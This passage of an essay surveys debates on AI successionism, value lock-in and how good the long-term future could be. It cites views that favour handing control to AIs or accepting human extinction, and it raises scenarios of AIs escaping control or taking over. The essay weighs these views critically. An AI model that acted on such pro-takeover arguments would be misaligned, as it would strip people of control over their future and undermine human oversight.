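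Handing control to an AI that governed well could still be bad, depending on how much it matters that we choose for ourselves. According to Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Scott Alexander has written that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Zhou recoils from this idea. Most of us let adults choose their own jobs and spouses even when a wise guardian would choose better, which suggests that we value the choosing as well as the result. A benevolent AI would therefore leave many decisions to people, but they would have that freedom only as long as the AI allowed it.

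The case for permanent human control would be weaker if AIs turned out to be conscious and to want things for themselves. People would then be a small ruling class, and the arguments for keeping them in charge would resemble those that aristocrats once made for their own rule.

### The case for successors

Successionists usually start from the argument that if people matter because they can feel joy, love one another and understand the world, then a machine that could do these things should matter too, and preferring humans merely because they are human looks like a prejudice. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

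Many people with this view would not accept just any successor. In his interview series Worthy Successor, Daniel Faggella asks researchers and philosophers which minds would deserve to steer the future after humanity. Hanson said in his episode that a successor must be adaptive, which is closer to a minimum requirement than a full account of worth. He thinks our own civilisation is ceasing to be adaptive because of cultural drift.

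Other defenders appeal to evolution. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist". Succession wouldn't need advocates if it were inevitable, and if people can prevent it, they need another reason to let it happen. Sutton has offered one, saying that human extinction would be acceptable if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That is a claim about what is good, and it depends on a condition that is far from established.

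The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term obscures a larger group of people, who reject replacement by AIs but want transformed humans, such as uploaded minds, to supersede our species. Torres regards both futures as the end of humanity. But a person who chose to upload their mind would probably see a great difference between that and being replaced by an AI.

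### Hendrycks's attack, and some replies

Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) mainly criticizes utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AIs could be happier than people and far more numerous, a utilitarian might prefer a universe full of them. Hendrycks thinks this reasoning is more dangerous than open enthusiasm for replacing humans because it sounds compassionate. He cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. Because these are one person's estimates, they show only that some AI professionals hold these views.

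A utilitarian might reply that people and happy AIs could both have what they need. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, so leaving the planet to humans would deprive a space-faring civilisation of almost nothing. Hendrycks mentions a proposal of this kind by Bostrom, but answers that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. He imagines voters deciding to limit AIs' power permanently. Utilitarians at an AI company might think this wasted an enormous amount of future happiness, and release AIs able to take control, knowing that people might not survive.

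The scenario is possible, but a careful utilitarian would have strong reasons not to act this way. An AI that escaped control might care about nobody's wellbeing, including that of other AIs. If the future could last for billions of years, waiting a century to find out whether machines are conscious would use up less than a ten-millionth of it. The most ambitious utilitarians should therefore be among the most patient, though this assumes that voters could later change their minds.

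Hendrycks also quotes people who favour giving AIs power. Matthew Adelstein would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy. Much of the remaining evidence concerns friendships and marriages between AI company staff and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These relationships are evidence of influence, but they don't show what anyone would do in a crisis.

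Effective altruists disagreed about the attack. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post, praised it as well informed and urged others to have an answer ready. One answer is that an unpopular conclusion does not refute a moral theory, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartial concern for everyone implied.

Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which each person's concern for others depends on how closely they are connected. Under this theory, people could be kind to AIs without letting AIs replace them. It matches how most parents feel about their children, but people have also used closeness to justify neglecting foreigners and other races. The theory therefore needs an account of which connections count, and a successionist could reply that AIs trained on human culture are closely connected to us.

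### Value lock-in

An opponent of succession might want to keep human values from ever changing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in their 2022 paper *AGI and Lock-In* that machine intelligence could make this possible. They concluded that institutions run by AGI could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Past rulers failed to make their values last because they died, their officials disobeyed, and later readers reinterpreted their laws. An AGI that understood its founders' intentions could apply those intentions to cases the founders never imagined. Comparing several stored copies of the record would correct nearly all copying errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, and the majority version is used, the chance of a wrong result there is about three in a trillion.

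Outside threats are harder to remove. If an institution has a constant yearly chance *r* of losing control, it survives for *T* years with probability e^(−*rT*). A dynasty with a 1% yearly risk has even odds of lasting 69 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and his co-authors think such stability would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military power supported the institution. A single country with powerful rivals could hardly count on it. Developers would also have to make AGI reliably pursue the chosen values, which they can't yet do.

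Locking in values is dangerous because the founders might be wrong. A Greek city that had locked in Aristotle's views would have kept slavery for ever, and every intelligent guardian of its constitution would have defended the practice.

### How much a good future could miss

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who think about the long run focus too much on whether civilisation survives and too little on how good the future will be. In his example, civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could, so the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible if civilisation survives would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first, though it could be much harder to achieve.

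MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that even if everyone is free and rich, one serious moral mistake could lose most of the future's value, which would explain a figure as low as 10%. People might mistreat billions of digital minds, for example, or create far fewer happy lives than they could. Several smaller mistakes could also lose most of the value. If a future's value is the product of five factors and we get each one 70% right, we achieve only 17% of what was possible.

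MacAskill's argument depends on how value adds up. If goodness has an upper limit that a large, happy civilisation nearly reaches, an ordinary good future is close to the best. Someone might also refuse to judge a decent world by how far it falls short of an ideal one. But anyone who accepts even part of the argument has a reason to fear locking in today's values, which probably contain mistakes we can't see. Letting values drift would not solve this, because changes that nobody chose are as likely to introduce mistakes as to correct them.

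### Between drift and lock-in

Carlsmith suggests that people could prevent a worthless future without fixing their present values. They could leave room for changes they would endorse after reflection, and protect the conditions for changing one's mind well, such as free argument, honest advisers, several centres of power and reversible decisions. This would still lock in some values, such as open argument, which many past societies did not share. It would also need enough coordination to stop competitors from gaining by abandoning these protections.

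People would need some way to tell moral progress from drift. One test is whether reasons could persuade informed people who held the losing view, as they sometimes persuaded defenders of slavery. AI makes this test less reliable, because a sufficiently persuasive system might get people to endorse almost anything. Even honest reflection might not lead everyone to the same conclusions. Two people who began with the same values could end up disagreeing because they had read different books first.

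Reviewing important decisions at fixed intervals would help only if the intervals suited the speed of change. Reviews every twenty years might work at 3% annual growth, because the economy would not quite double between them. At 30%, the economy would be 190 times as large by the next review, and the groups that had gained most might be too powerful to overrule.

It is also hard to say which values such a system should protect. A gentleman who fought duels in 1800 might have called honour fundamental, but most of his descendants do not miss it. Very general values, such as fairness, have survived every transition so far, partly because they can mean almost anything. A very specific value, such as a particular form of marriage, is easy to recognise but more likely to be a mistake or to suit only one kind of economy.

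We could ask whether we would still want each of our values if it stopped being useful. Friendship, for instance, gives people allies and help when they are ill. If machines provided both, some people would still want friends and others might find that they had mainly wanted the help. Few of us can answer confidently in advance, since friendship has always been useful.

That uncertainty is a reason to keep several ways of life going instead of choosing one. In a very rich world, a small share of resources could support communities that kept older values, much as some countries now leave land to people who live by hunting. If the majority later decided that it had given up something important, it could learn from people who still practised it. Those communities would need protection from neighbours who could attack them or outbid them for land, and their members would need the right to leave.
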